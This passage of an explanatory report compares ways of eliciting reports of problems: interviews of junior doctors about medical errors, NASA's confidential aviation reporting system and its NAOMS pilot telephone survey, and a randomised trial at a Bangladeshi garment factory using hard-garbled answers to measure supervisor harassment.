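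In twelve weeks, the project collected 110 events, 100 of them by asking the junior doctors. The events comprised 29 injuries, 52 near misses and 29 other problems with the quality of care. The hospital's ordinary incident system recorded 58 incidents over the same period, including only one of the events that the junior doctors described.

The ordinary system, in turn, held dozens of incidents that the doctors did not mention. A hospital that replaced its volunteered reports with interviews of doctors would have lost nearly all of these. The errors an organisation learns about depend on which staff it asks. In MDedge, the researcher Chaudhry explains that pharmacists notice drug errors, and that nurses notice different errors from junior doctors, who notice different ones from senior doctors.

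Patient records corroborated 72.9% of Weingart's events. Some of the rest may have been misunderstandings or slips of memory, but records are also poor evidence of omissions. If a doctor should have examined a patient more thoroughly and didn't, the chart may not show it. A similar project in obstetrics and gynaecology collected reports of 82 events. Patient records corroborated 76% of them, and the hospital's incident reports contained two.

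This also affects the inspector general's figures, because investigators found their 302 events in records and so did not count harm that left no clear trace there. If staff had rarely reported that harm either, the systems captured less than 14% of the total. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* calls record review the most useful method for estimating how often patients suffer harm, but notes that it is slow and expensive, and that reviewers often can't ask the people involved for more information. However, the overlap between two incomplete sources can help to estimate what both missed.

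Junior doctors in these interviews could name obstacles to good care that were someone else's fault, so their answers were not necessarily confessions. In Weingart's study, 12.7% of the problems were failures by the laboratory to perform a test. The most common problem, inadequate evaluation of the patient, accounted for 16.4% and might have been the speaker's own failing or a colleague's. Junior doctors evidently tell a peer a great deal when asked what went wrong, but fewer might have answered if a senior doctor had asked about their own mistakes.

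### How much of the gain comes from being asked?

Weingart's interviews differed from the incident system in almost every respect. A peer who promised confidentiality questioned doctors at a set time, and they could answer aloud instead of filling in a form. The question also covered more than a typical incident form does. Any of these differences could have produced part of the gain.

One comparison within the study separates some of the possible explanations. Queries by email brought in reports at 0.16 times the rate of other queries (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49), so in-person questions brought in reports at between 2 and 20 times the rate of email. Both methods came with a promise of confidentiality and covered a broad subject, so neither feature is likely to explain the difference. Both also reminded the doctors to think about problems. The interview added a person waiting for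 an answer and an easier way to give one. Doctors could leave an error unreported by ignoring an email, without having to tell a colleague on the ward that nothing went wrong.

The estimate is imprecise, and Weingart did not assign the two methods at random. If the investigators tended to use email on quieter days, or for doctors who were hard to find, this would exaggerate the difference. O'Neil's doctors also reported by email, and they matched the record review, so email can work. The safest interpretation is that questions are much less effective at prompting reports when people can ignore them.

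Reports also fell on days when doctors moved to a new service, to 0.12 times the usual rate, although this estimate is even less precise. A doctor who arrived that morning has seen little of her patients' care, so she has few errors to report, however well she is questioned. Her lack of reports therefore doesn't show whether she is candid.

*Getting doctors to report medical errors* describes Project DISCLOSE, which gave doctors a simplified form that they could complete where they were treating patients. With this form and no interviewer, they reported more errors, of more kinds, and were more satisfied with the process. Some of the apparent effect of questioning in Weingart's study may therefore come from doctors not having to use the ordinary form.

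A randomised trial by Bent, Padula and Avins (2006) tested the effect of asking more specific questions, but in patients describing their own symptoms. Some answered an open question about whether they had had any medical problems, and others completed a checklist of common side effects. About three quarters of the checklist group reported at least one problem, compared with about one in seven of the open-question group. The patients had no fault to admit and nothing to fear from answering, so the trial doesn't show whether a checklist would make a doctor admit an error. It does show that people leave out a great deal simply because a general question doesn't bring it to mind, or because they don't think the questioner wants to hear it.

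That fits the 62% of events that hospital staff supposedly did not think were reportable. A checklist can instead cause over-reporting, by prompting people to tick ordinary complaints unrelated to their treatment.

The effect of protecting staff who report errors is the hardest to judge. When researchers surveyed junior doctors, 28.5% said they worried about disciplinary action and 40.8% said they did not, while over half said they forget to report when the ward is busy. For this group, reminders may increase reporting more than promises of protection do. But Weingart offered confidentiality to everybody, so his results can't show what would have happened without it. The low yield of the emails suggests only that confidentiality isn't enough to make people write in.

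The hospital evidence suggests that telling staff clearly what to report matters most, since this could affect up to 62% of all events, compared with 25% for the acknowledged lapses. Once staff know what to report, asking them in person seems to bring out far more than sending a message. Neither conclusion comes from an experiment that varied one factor at a time, and in a hospital with punitive management, protecting staff who report might matter most.

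### What eight nursing units can support

Edmondson's 1996 study found higher detected rates of drug errors in better-led hospital units. If she was right that nurses in those units were more willing to disclose errors, the same question will get different answers on two wards of the same hospital, depending on how each is led.

Her sample of eight units is too small to support much more than that suggestion. With eight observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. Even a correlation of 0.75 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 (very weak) to 0.95 (nearly perfect). A single unusual unit could also change the result substantially.

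Another possible explanation is that good managers attract difficult patients who need more drugs, which gives nurses more chances to make errors. But Edmondson also sent a research assistant, who did not know the error rates, to observe the units, and he independently found that some were much more open about mistakes than others. This makes her interpretation more plausible. The study doesn't measure how many additional reports a better manager would produce, and it doesn't establish that a high error count is a sign of good leadership.

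### What prompting costs

O'Neil's figures make prompting look cheap only by comparison with a full search of the records. Interviews also take up the time of the people who answer. As an invented example, suppose a colleague spends three minutes a day with each of 15 doctors for 60 working days. That takes 45 hours of the doctors' time and 45 of the interviewer's. If the doctors report 100 events, each report takes 54 minutes of staff time. If only about a quarter of the events are injuries, as in Weingart's study, the hospital spends about three and a half hours of staff time for each injury it learns about, not counting any investigation.

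Many reports will seem trivial. In Project DISCLOSE, 41% of the events had reached patients without harming them. Hospitals shouldn't discard such reports, because a harmless error can show where a serious one may happen next, but somebody has to read and assess them. In the 2012 study, 16 of the 34 administrators interviewed said that reports often needed further investigation before they provided meaningful information.

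Hospitals already struggle to follow up on the reports they have. In the 2012 study, they investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed policies or practices after 5. Of the 48 captured events from 2018 that investigators had enough information about, hospitals had looked into only 17. If prompting doubled the number of reports and the safety office stayed the same size, a smaller share would get a proper investigation. Staff might then conclude that reporting is pointless, already a common complaint in the studies that Archer and colleagues reviewed.

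Fatigue is a more speculative drawback, because Weingart's project lasted only twelve weeks and O'Neil's four months. People may answer carefully while researchers are taking an interest in their work, then less carefully when the same question arrives every morning for years. A tired doctor who has learned that any other answer leads to a five-minute conversation will find it easy to say that everything went well, and may not think of it as a lie. This is worse for the hospital than an unanswered email, because it is recorded as an assurance that nothing happened. Regular checks of a sample of records could reveal the problem. If doctors report less and less while the records show as much harm as before, they have probably stopped thinking about the question before they answer.

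## Airline pilots: a protected reporting system and a telephone survey

Since 1976, the American space agency NASA has collected voluntary reports of aviation safety problems through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which protects the people who send them. Between 2001 and 2004, NASA also ran a telephone survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), in which interviewers asked randomly chosen pilots how often particular things had gone wrong on their flights.

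### How a report loses its name

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

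The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates. It agreed to fund a national reporting system but asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) allows anyone to submit a report, including controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. Airline and air taxi pilots send the most. In February 2026, they sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, while controllers sent 266 and mechanics sent 260.

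Each form includes a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days and decide how to handle it. If it describes a hazard such as a faulty navigation aid, they can send a warning, without names, to whoever can fix the problem. They may also telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts remove identifying details from the reports they select for the public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

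A report is therefore confidential while the analysts have the strip and anonymous afterwards. Unlike an ordinary anonymous note, this system lets the analysts ask the reporter questions at the start and leaves the reporter with a receipt.

### What the receipt is worth

The FAA promises not to seek these reports from NASA or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it, the pilot can produce the receipt. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if the case meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation,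 or of when they became aware of it or should have.

People who report accidents or crimes lose their confidentiality as well as their immunity. NASA tells people not to send such reports to ASRS and forwards any it receives to the authorities with names attached. The protection therefore covers near misses and minor violations much better than the events with the worst consequences.

In the opening section's cost model, the FAA's waiver removes most of the penalty s for pilots who report, so it most benefits those who expect to be found out. Suppose a pilot counts a suspension as a loss of 10 and filling in the form as a loss of 1. If the FAA has a 50% chance of discovering the violation without the report, reporting saves the pilot an expected 5. If the chance is 2%, reporting saves only 0.2, which is less than the loss from filling in the form. NASA therefore probably receives a disproportionate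 number of reports about mistakes that someone else also noticed, although many people presumably report because they want a hazard fixed.

ASRS combines an independent recipient, the removal of names and a waiver of penalties, so its success cannot show which of these persuades people to report. Denmark's 2001 law on non-punitive aviation reporting is more useful for separating the effects of protection and questioning, because it changed the protection without adding a direct question. Direct questioning could not explain an increase in reports after such a law, but publicity about the law could explain part of it, so the increase would not measure the effect of protection exactly.

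### Why two million reports do not give a rate

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month by 2023. The total now exceeds 2.3 million. These figures show that people use the system, but they are weak evidence of whether flying has become more or less safe. For example, reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

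People write to ASRS only when they have something to report, so analysts can't use the reports alone to calculate an error rate per flight. As in hospitals, the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report, which can change suddenly. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives an example from the director of ASRS. In 2006, reports of pilots using the wrong runway jumped after a fatal accident in Kentucky in which a crew had turned onto a runway too short for take-off. The accident is much more likely to have made pilots notice or report such mistakes than to have made them commit more.

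### Asking pilots at random

NASA began the NAOMS project in 1997, when the American government wanted to cut the rate of fatal aviation accidents by 80 percent within ten years and needed a way to track smaller problems that might precede accidents. Interviewers asked pilots what had gone wrong and how many hours and flights they had flown, so the researchers could calculate how often problems occurred, which ASRS reports alone don't allow. Because the researchers chose whom to call, they also heard from pilots who had nothing to report.

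Interviewers had completed 25,720 interviews with airline pilots by the end of 2004, according to GAO. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), an independent committee's review, gives a figure of 25,105, plus 4,777 interviews in a shorter survey of general aviation pilots, who mostly fly private and business aircraft. For most of the survey, interviewers asked pilots about the previous 60 days, typically how many times an aircraft on which they were a crew member had experienced a particular event.

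More than 80% of the pilots whom interviewers located and considered eligible completed the interview, but interviewers never located about 24% of the sample. GAO puts the true response rate at 64% to 67%, depending on how many of the missing pilots were eligible. That is still high for a telephone survey, but the project's staff did not investigate whether the missing pilots differed from the others.

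NASA promised pilots confidentiality. Interviewers did not ask for the date of an event, the flight or the airline, and Battelle, the contractor that ran the survey, stored names and answers in separate systems. The project's staff called the answers "functionally anonymous". Unlike ASRS, the survey offered no immunity. NASA officials later worried that pilots might have assumed it did, but GAO found no evidence either way.

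These precautions also made the answers harder to check. Battelle had planned to call some pilots back and repeat key questions, but never did because of concerns about confidentiality. Some early participants chose a code word so that researchers could link their interviews without knowing their names, but the researchers could not match anyone who forgot the word. An organisation that wants honest answers may likewise have to give up some ways of checking them.

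### The telephone and the memory

In a trial before the main survey, the researchers randomly assigned about 600 airline pilots to a postal questionnaire, a telephone interview or an in-person interview. They soon stopped the in-person interviews because of the cost. Of the pilots sent a questionnaire, 70% returned it, and they left 4.8% of the questions blank. The telephone interviews had an 81% response rate and no unanswered questions. Each telephone interview cost $85, compared with $67 for each completed postal questionnaire.

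The random assignment makes this better evidence than Weingart's comparison of emails and conversations with junior doctors. It shows that people are more likely to respond when someone is waiting for an answer, but not that they are more truthful, because the researchers had no independent record of what happened on the pilots' flights.

Even a pilot who tries to be truthful can misremember. The project's survey expert asked five pilots to write down from memory every take-off and landing of the past four weeks, then to do the same at home with their logbooks. He concluded that a recall period of one week was best. But take-offs are routine, and a pilot is likely to remember an engine failure for much longer. Pilots asked about only one week would also report so few rare events that NASA would have needed far more interviews.

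The trial compared six recall periods, from one week to six months. It suggested that pilots given only a week might be reporting too many events. Many complained that the week was too short, because they wanted to mention something that had happened just before it. Including such events would make the count too high, but over a longer period pilots may forget events and report too few. The team eventually chose 60 days as a compromise, after conducting about a quarter of the airline interviews under other, experimental conditions.

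### Bird strikes and engine failures

GAO compared the survey's results on bird strikes with the FAA's wildlife strike database and noted that the survey implied a much higher incidence. Some or all of the gap may come from what each source counts rather than from the effect of asking, because the FAA requires pilots to report only strikes that cause significant damage, whereas interviewers asked about every strike. GAO also cites an estimate that up to 80% of strikes on civil aircraft never reach the database. If that is right, a complete count could be five times the FAA's, even if no pilot had broken a rule or concealed anything.

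Two pilots can also report the same bird strike. Suppose 1,000 flights, each with two pilots, hit 10 birds. If interviewers reach all 2,000 pilots, they will hear 20 reports. The rate per pilot is still correct, since 20 reports from 2,000 pilots is 1%, but anyone who treats the reports as separate events will double the total. GAO suggests dividing each event by the number of crew who could have reported it. This is difficult with the actual data, because pilots who flew several types of aircraft did not say which one had hit the bird.

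The project's own team made a similar comparison for engine failures in 2004. The team inferred from the survey's higher figures that the FAA was under-reporting such failures, and the press later repeated this. The National Research Council objected that pilots and the FAA used different definitions. A pilot whose instruments indicate an engine failure will probably count it as one, but mechanics may later find that the engine was sound and its electronic control had shut it down. Pilots rarely see the results of such an inspection. The survey would therefore produce a higher figure than the FAA's even if every genuine failure were reported to both.

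### Questions that blur the count

Interviewers asked pilots how many times their aircraft had experienced "a hard landing", without defining the term. Even the pilots on the National Research Council's committee could not agree on a definition. One pilot might count every landing that startled the passengers, and another only those that required an inspection of the aircraft. The first could then report four hard landings and the second none, even if their landings had been identical.

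Another question was how often air traffic control had caused the aircraft to fly "at an undesirably high altitude or airspeed on approach". An answer of three could mean three approaches that were too high, three that were too fast, or a mixture. If the answer rose from three to five, the FAA could not tell which problem had become worse, and the two have different remedies.

The survey also combined different kinds of flying. Interviewers asked about "commercial" aircraft, which some pilots took to include business jets, and did not record the kind of operation in which each event occurred. The National Research Council calculated that between 1989 and 2008, the fatal accident rate was more than 33 times as high in air taxi and similar operations as in scheduled airlines. Over the same period, airline flying grew by 77% and the riskier flying shrank by 25%.

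A change in the mix of airline and charter pilots can look like a change in safety. In the invented example below, airline pilots always have 1 event per 1,000 hours and charter pilots always have 10.

| | Airline hours | Charter hours | Total events | Events per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80,000 | 20,000 | 280 | 2.8 |
| Later year | 90,000 | 10,000 | 190 | 1.9 |

The combined rate falls by about a third, although neither group has become safer. The National Research Council showed that this could happen in NAOMS, but not how much it affected the results. Several pilots had flown only business jets or other aircraft that scheduled airlines did not use, but most of the common aircraft in the survey belonged to the large airlines. About three quarters of the pilots reported flying only one model, so analysts could at least link those pilots' events to a type of aircraft.

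### The dispute over the results

In 2007, NASA refused a request from the Associated Press for the survey data. NASA said that releasing the data could damage public confidence in the airlines and harm them commercially (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). This is a poor reason to withhold safety data, and the refusal led to a congressional hearing that October. NASA started releasing edited versions of the data in December.

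Its officials also argued that someone might be able to identify individual pilots. GAO shared their concern for confidentiality but thought identification unlikely, and pointed out that other agencies let approved researchers use sensitive data under strict conditions.

The National Research Council concluded that nobody should use the public data to estimate rates or trends. Besides the faulty questions, it found many implausibly large figures for hours, flights and events. The sample over-represented wide-body aircraft and under-represented small ones. NASA had taken names from a public FAA list that pilots could opt out of, then selected those with certain qualifications. This left about 37,000 of an estimated 100,000 pilots and over-represented experienced captains. The committee saw only the edited data, which NASA had grouped by year, so it could not examine seasonal or other short-term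 changes. It still regarded sample surveys as a valid way to study aviation safety.

GAO was less critical, finding that the project had largely followed accepted principles of survey design. It called the project "a successful proof of concept" that would need revision before being repeated. GAO also thought the sampling carried a high risk of error and questioned whether there were enough interviews. With 8,000 interviews a year, the researchers expected to detect a 20% change for only about half of the main safety questions. A statistician who had worked with the team estimated that measuring a very rare event, such as complete engine failure, would require a sample of about 40,000 pilots. The actual sample was about 7,000 a year, and it is smaller still when analysts look at small and large aircraft separately.

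FAA officials accepted that the survey might show relative trends, but not that it could produce reliable rates, because it depended on pilots' perceptions. A related complaint was that pilots often don't know what caused an event. GAO replied that a pilot doesn't need to know why an event happened to report it.

Connors, Mauro and Statler (2012) defended the project in *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)*. They concluded from a demonstration with nearly 20,000 airline pilots that the method can provide a statistically sound basis for evaluating trends. They had an interest in the outcome, as Connors had presented the project to the FAA on NASA's behalf, but the argument has merit. If pilots mention 60% of bird strikes every year, the survey will underestimate the number of strikes but correctly show a 20% fall. The National Research Council accepted that biases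 distort trends less when they stay constant.

One early result supports this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave pilots a reason to stay in the cockpit, the rate at which they left it to deal with disruptive passengers fell from about 800 to 300 per 100,000 flight hours. The rates of bird strikes and shifting cargo, which the attacks would not be expected to affect, barely changed. If pilots had merely become less willing to talk to NASA, all three rates would probably have fallen.

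The survey could therefore detect a large, sudden change. It is less convincing as evidence about a gradual change of 20%, because a shift in the mix of pilots could produce or conceal one. Connors and colleagues and the National Research Council could both be largely right, since the former defended the method and the latter rejected the public data.

### How much can be attributed to asking?

The telephone survey produced a higher count of bird strikes, but interviewers used a wider definition than the FAA, and several pilots could report the same strike. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from asking pilots.

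Many of the questions also had little to do with the pilot's own errors. Nobody is to blame for most bird strikes, and a pilot who reports a hard landing may be describing a colleague's. The question about approaches that were too high or too fast even attributed the problem to air traffic control. NASA's researchers deliberately avoided assigning blame because they feared that pilots would otherwise report less. That was sensible for a survey of hazards, but the answers mostly show what people will say about events they witnessed. Pilots might have been much less forthcoming if asked how many mistakes they had made.

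The survey shows that thousands of busy professionals will answer detailed questions about safety when the questioner promises confidentiality and has no power to punish them. It gives every pilot in the sample the same prompt, so a single accident in the news should distort its results less than those of ASRS. The accident could still affect what pilots notice and remember.

A better test of the effect of asking would have the interviewer follow each event a pilot described by asking whether they had already reported it to ASRS or their airline. Researchers could use the share who said no to measure how much the interview had added, without matching events to another database. They could calculate that share separately for the pilots' own errors and for events they had only witnessed.

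## Garment workers: a survey that makes a yes answer deniable

The airline pilots had to rely on a promise of confidentiality, and a leak of their names and answers together would have exposed what they said. Hard garbling protects people even after a leak, because a recorded "yes" may have come from the computer rather than the person. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, where interviewers asked workers whether their supervisors had threatened, hit or sexually harassed them.

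The experiment is useful for understanding error reporting, even though these workers were not admitting mistakes. Unlike the hospital and aviation studies, it randomly varied how deniable an answer was while asking everyone the same questions.

### What the workers heard

The manufacturer employs more than 25,000 people in about half a dozen factories. Most of its workers are women, and more than 90% of its managers are men. Its senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff, which is hard to find out in this industry. In an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. The gap is large enough to suggest that victims kept quiet, but it doesn't prove it, because several people can witness the same incident.

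The trial ran from September to November 2021, according to its registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*. The researchers tried to reach 3,578 workers from 112 production teams at two factories and interviewed 2,245 of them. Most of the others never answered the phone. The interviewers, all women, worked for a university research institute and called outside working hours. They told workers that senior management would see only combined results.

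Interviewers asked every worker the same three questions, one for each kind of harassment. Each time, the interviewer asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of the following to them against their will in the past year, then read out a list. The list for physical harassment included hitting, slapping and tripping. Workers gave a single yes or no for the whole list, so they did not have to say which of these had happened.

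A computer randomly assigned workers, within each team and sex, to direct questioning or hard garbling. Interviewers in the direct group recorded each answer as given. Those in the garbled group first explained that the system would record every "yes" as "yes" and sometimes a "no" as "yes" too. At least one in five responses would be recorded as "yes", so they could promise each worker that "you won't be the only one saying YES". They then checked that the worker had understood.

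Before the calls, the researchers chose two of every ten consecutive workers whose answer would be recorded as "yes" whatever they said. Interviewers entered the answers as encrypted numeric codes and did not know which workers had been chosen. One interviewer entered the codes wrongly, so the researchers discarded her 101 interviews. They also discarded an interview with a worker under 18, leaving 2,143 interviews.

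The interviewer on the phone still heard each worker's actual answer, so garbling protected workers only from people who saw the records later, including the researchers. A manager who questions an employee face to face can't offer this protection, because she hears the answer herself.

### How much reporting rose

The table compares garbling with the most ordinary version of the survey, in which interviewers asked directly, made little small talk and asked for the worker's team and supervisor. The intervals come from the standard errors that Boudreau and colleagues report.

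| Harassment in the past year | Direct question | Increase from garbling, in percentage points (95% interval) | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 (1.5 to 7.4) | 14.4% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.8) | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 (2.5 to 7.0) | 6.6% |

Boudreau and colleagues describe these as increases of 45%, 290% and 271%. The last two figures are so large partly because very few workers reported physical or sexual harassment when asked directly. The comparison group had roughly 400 workers, so the 1.5% who reported physical harassment were about six people. If two more workers in that group had reported it, the increase would have been about 190% instead of 290%. The increases in percentage points are a better guide.

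The intervals also depend on the statistical method. The researchers had planned a more conventional calculation but changed it to account for the fixed two in ten. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides about the same experiment, gives standard errors from the conventional method that are about 40% to 70% larger. With these, the interval for threats runs from 0.4 to 8.7 points. All three intervals remain above zero, but the sizes of the increases are less certain than they appear in the table.

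When workers in the direct group reported harassment, interviewers asked whether they had already reported it through one of the factory's own channels. Boudreau and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much the company would have learned without a survey. The next table compares this estimate with the reporting rates for all workers in the direct and garbled groups. These rates differ slightly from those above because they include every version of the survey.

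| | Factory's own channels | Direct question | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

On these figures, direct questioning revealed 1.5 to 2.3 times as much harassment as the factory's channels, and garbling revealed considerably more than direct questioning. Only the comparison between direct questioning and garbling is based on random assignment. The figures for the factory's channels come from what workers told interviewers, not from complaint files, so they leave out anyone who had complained to the factory but would not tell an interviewer.

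Garbling raised reports of threats by 12.2 points among men and 2.7 points among women, though the increase among women could be due to chance. But men made up less than a fifth of the sample, and for physical and sexual harassment the difference between the sexes was too uncertain to interpret.

### Small talk and team names

The researchers also tested two simpler ways of making workers feel safe. Some interviewers spent several extra minutes building rapport by chatting about family and hobbies. In a longer version, they also let the worker ask questions and shared an experience of their own. Separately, some workers did not have to name their production team or supervisor, so a leaked answer would be harder to trace to them.

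Neither measure clearly changed reporting. Rapport changed it by +1.1 points for threats, −0.9 for physical harassment and +1.9 for sexual harassment, with standard errors of about 2 points. Leaving out the team questions changed it by +1.0, +2.8 and +0.5 respectively, with similar uncertainty. The measures may still work, because an effect of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected. Rapport may have increased reporting among women and reduced it among men, perhaps because men grew suspicious when a woman they didn't know asked about their hobbies.

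The result for team names has changed between versions of the paper. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft, reported that asking for less identifying information raised reports of threats by 39% and of physical harassment by 279%. The later analysis supports neither claim. The draft also estimated that garbling raised reports of threats by 56%, of physical harassment by 295% and of sexual harassment by 306%. The later estimates for garbling are smaller, but all three are still statistically significant.

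The measures may work better in combination. Workers who had garbling but no short chat, and who were asked the team questions, reported no more threats than the comparison group, though they reported nearly 5 points more physical and sexual harassment. Those who had garbling and a short chat, and were not asked the team questions, reported 6.5 points more threats, 7.9 points more physical harassment and 8.7 points more sexual harassment. Perhaps workers need to trust the interviewer before they believe what she says about the computer. But the combined effect was reliably larger than the sum of the separate effects only for threats, so this remains a plausible guess.

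### Recovering the real rate

Garbling adds a known number of false entries, and a researcher can subtract them. Let p be the share of workers who really answer "yes", and g the share of "no" answers that the computer records as "yes". The records then contain the p who said "yes" plus a fraction g of the 1 − p who said "no", so the recorded rate R is

R = p + (1 − p)g.

Subtracting g from both sides gives R − g = p(1 − g), and therefore

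p = (R − g) / (1 − g).

Suppose that 57 of 1,000 workers answer "yes" to the question about physical harassment, matching the estimated 5.7%, and that g, the probability that the computer changes a "no" to a "yes", is 0.2. The computer records the 57 "yes" answers correctly and changes about 189 of the 943 "no" answers to "yes". The company sees about 246 "yes" answers, or 24.6%. A researcher who knows g can calculate the original rate as (0.2456 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.057 without knowing what any individual said.

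The chance that a worker really gave the "yes" recorded for her is p/R, which is 57 out of 246, or 23%. A recorded "no" is always genuine. Someone who finds a worker's "yes" in a leaked file should therefore think it about four times as likely as before that she complained, but she probably didn't. The protection is weaker for more common problems. For example, 13.5% of workers reported threats, so a recorded "yes" to that question is genuine 44% of the time.

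The calculation requires an accurate value of g, the share of "no" answers the computer switches to "yes". If g had been 21% and the researcher had assumed 20%, the correct estimate would have been about 4.5% instead of 5.7%. Boudreau and colleagues therefore used the share of workers actually assigned an automatic "yes" in each group, which differed slightly from 20%. The need for accuracy also made it worth removing a single careless interviewer.

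### The price of protection

A higher g makes each "yes" easier to deny, but makes the company's estimate less precise and its records less useful for finding people who need help. The table applies the formulas to 1,000 workers of whom 5.7% say "yes", assuming the computer decides independently for each "no". The margin of error is half the width of a 95% interval.

| Share of "no" answers switched (g) | Recorded "yes" answers | Chance that one is genuine | Margin of error for p |
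|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 100% | 1.4 points |
| 1% | 66 | 86% | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 246 | 23% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 529 | 11% | 6.2 points |

If each answer had a 50% chance of being automatically recorded as "yes", the company could hardly tell whether 1% or 11% of its workers had complained. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this problem by automatically recording exactly two in every ten answers as "yes", so the number didn't vary by chance. At this 20% rate, fixing the number cuts the margin of error from 3.3 percentage points to about 1.6, close to that of a direct question.

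Fixing the number of automatic "yes" answers gives workers less protection if the records leak. If a supervisor obtains the answers of ten workers, knows that exactly two are automatic, and sees three recorded "yes" answers, he knows that at least one worker complained. If the computer had switched each "no" independently, all three could have been switched by chance. The researchers accepted this risk because they wanted to estimate how harassment was distributed across teams, and they suggest independent switching where leaks are a serious danger.

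An estimated 72% of teams had at least one worker reporting threats, 40% had one reporting sexual harassment and 25% had one reporting physical harassment. Few of these teams had a second worker reporting the same kind of harassment: 17% for threats, 8% for sexual harassment and 14% for physical harassment. The company could not have solved the problem by dismissing a handful of supervisors, and waiting for two complaints before investigating would have meant ignoring most cases. It could learn this without knowing who had complained, but only because workers had named their teams.

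Garbled records are much less helpful for handling individual cases. In the example with 1,000 workers, the company would have to contact 246 people to find the 57 who had actually said "yes". Anyone who then gave details would also lose the protection that had made them willing to answer. Boudreau and colleagues suggest responses mild enough to be fair on weak evidence, such as sending a supervisor on a training course, reviewing him more thoroughly or moving the worker to another team. Firing the supervisor would require stronger evidence than a garbled "yes".

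### Why false entries can discourage retaliation

If a company investigates only when someone complains, a supervisor under investigation can infer that somebody complained, even without seeing the complaint. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, show mathematically how he can use that inference to threaten workers. He warns a worker that he will punish her if anyone investigates him. If the threat works, she stays silent and he never has to carry it out. A company that responds too readily to complaints may therefore stop receiving them.

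Garbling weakens the supervisor's threat. He learns less from a recorded "yes" because most workers with one did not complain. If he punishes all of them, he mainly hurts workers who kept quiet, and he has to carry out his threat far more often. A worker also gains less by staying silent. With g at 20%, a worker who answers "no" still has a 20% chance of a recorded "yes", so complaining raises that chance by 80 percentage points instead of 100.

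This reasoning assumes that supervisors know about the garbling. A supervisor who doesn't know will treat every recorded "yes" as a complaint, and workers who said "no" could suffer for it. Two weeks later, the researchers found no sign that workers in the garbled group were worse off, but the company had not acted against any individual supervisor. Boudreau and colleagues also warn in their slides that supervisors might eventually respond to garbling with harsher retaliation.

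*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, recommends introducing such a system in stages. The organisation should first get people to complain, then take stronger action while keeping complaints just as hard to identify. The Bangladeshi experiment tested only the first stage, since a complaint only changed a total that executives saw. Workers might be more cautious if their answers could start an investigation.

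*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments that broadly support the theory. Hard garbling worked better than direct questions when people feared retaliation. Randomised response, in which a chance device whose result only the respondent sees helps determine the answer, did better than predicted. In theory it should fail because frightened respondents can ignore the device and say "no", while hard garbling does not depend on their cooperation. Participants moved closer to the predicted behaviour when they could learn from others' experience, so randomised response may become less effective in an organisation that uses it repeatedly. A small number of false accusations persisted and slightly biased the estimates.

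### Are the extra reports true?

Nobody had an independent record of what the supervisors had done. The formula recovers the share of workers who said "yes", whether or not they were telling the truth. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers did not invent harassment. Their main reasons are that reporting harassment carries a stigma and that few workers reported it when asked directly. They also looked for indirect signs of false reports.

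Garbling may have confused workers, who had less than seven years of schooling on average. About 9% of the garbled group got at least one of the two true-or-false comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers treated all of these workers as having said "no" to the harassment questions, the increases fell to between 3.5 and 3.9 points but remained clear. This check could miss some confused workers, because the correct answer to both comprehension questions was "true", so someone who simply agreed with the interviewer would have passed.

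Workers might also have used the deniability to falsely report a supervisor whose job they wanted. The factories informally expect supervisors to have at least eight years of schooling, so the researchers checked whether garbling had more effect on workers who met this standard. They found no consistent pattern, but among women the increase in reports of sexual harassment came almost entirely from those with more schooling. These women may have wanted the supervisor's job, or they may have understood the garbling better. The difference may also be due to chance, since it was only one of several comparisons.

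Right after the harassment questions, interviewers asked everyone directly whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The garbled group answered "yes" only 0.7 points more often than the direct group, a difference well within chance. This helps to rule out a general tendency to say "yes". The workers had apparently noticed that they could no longer deny their answers, or at least had not become more willing to complain about everything.

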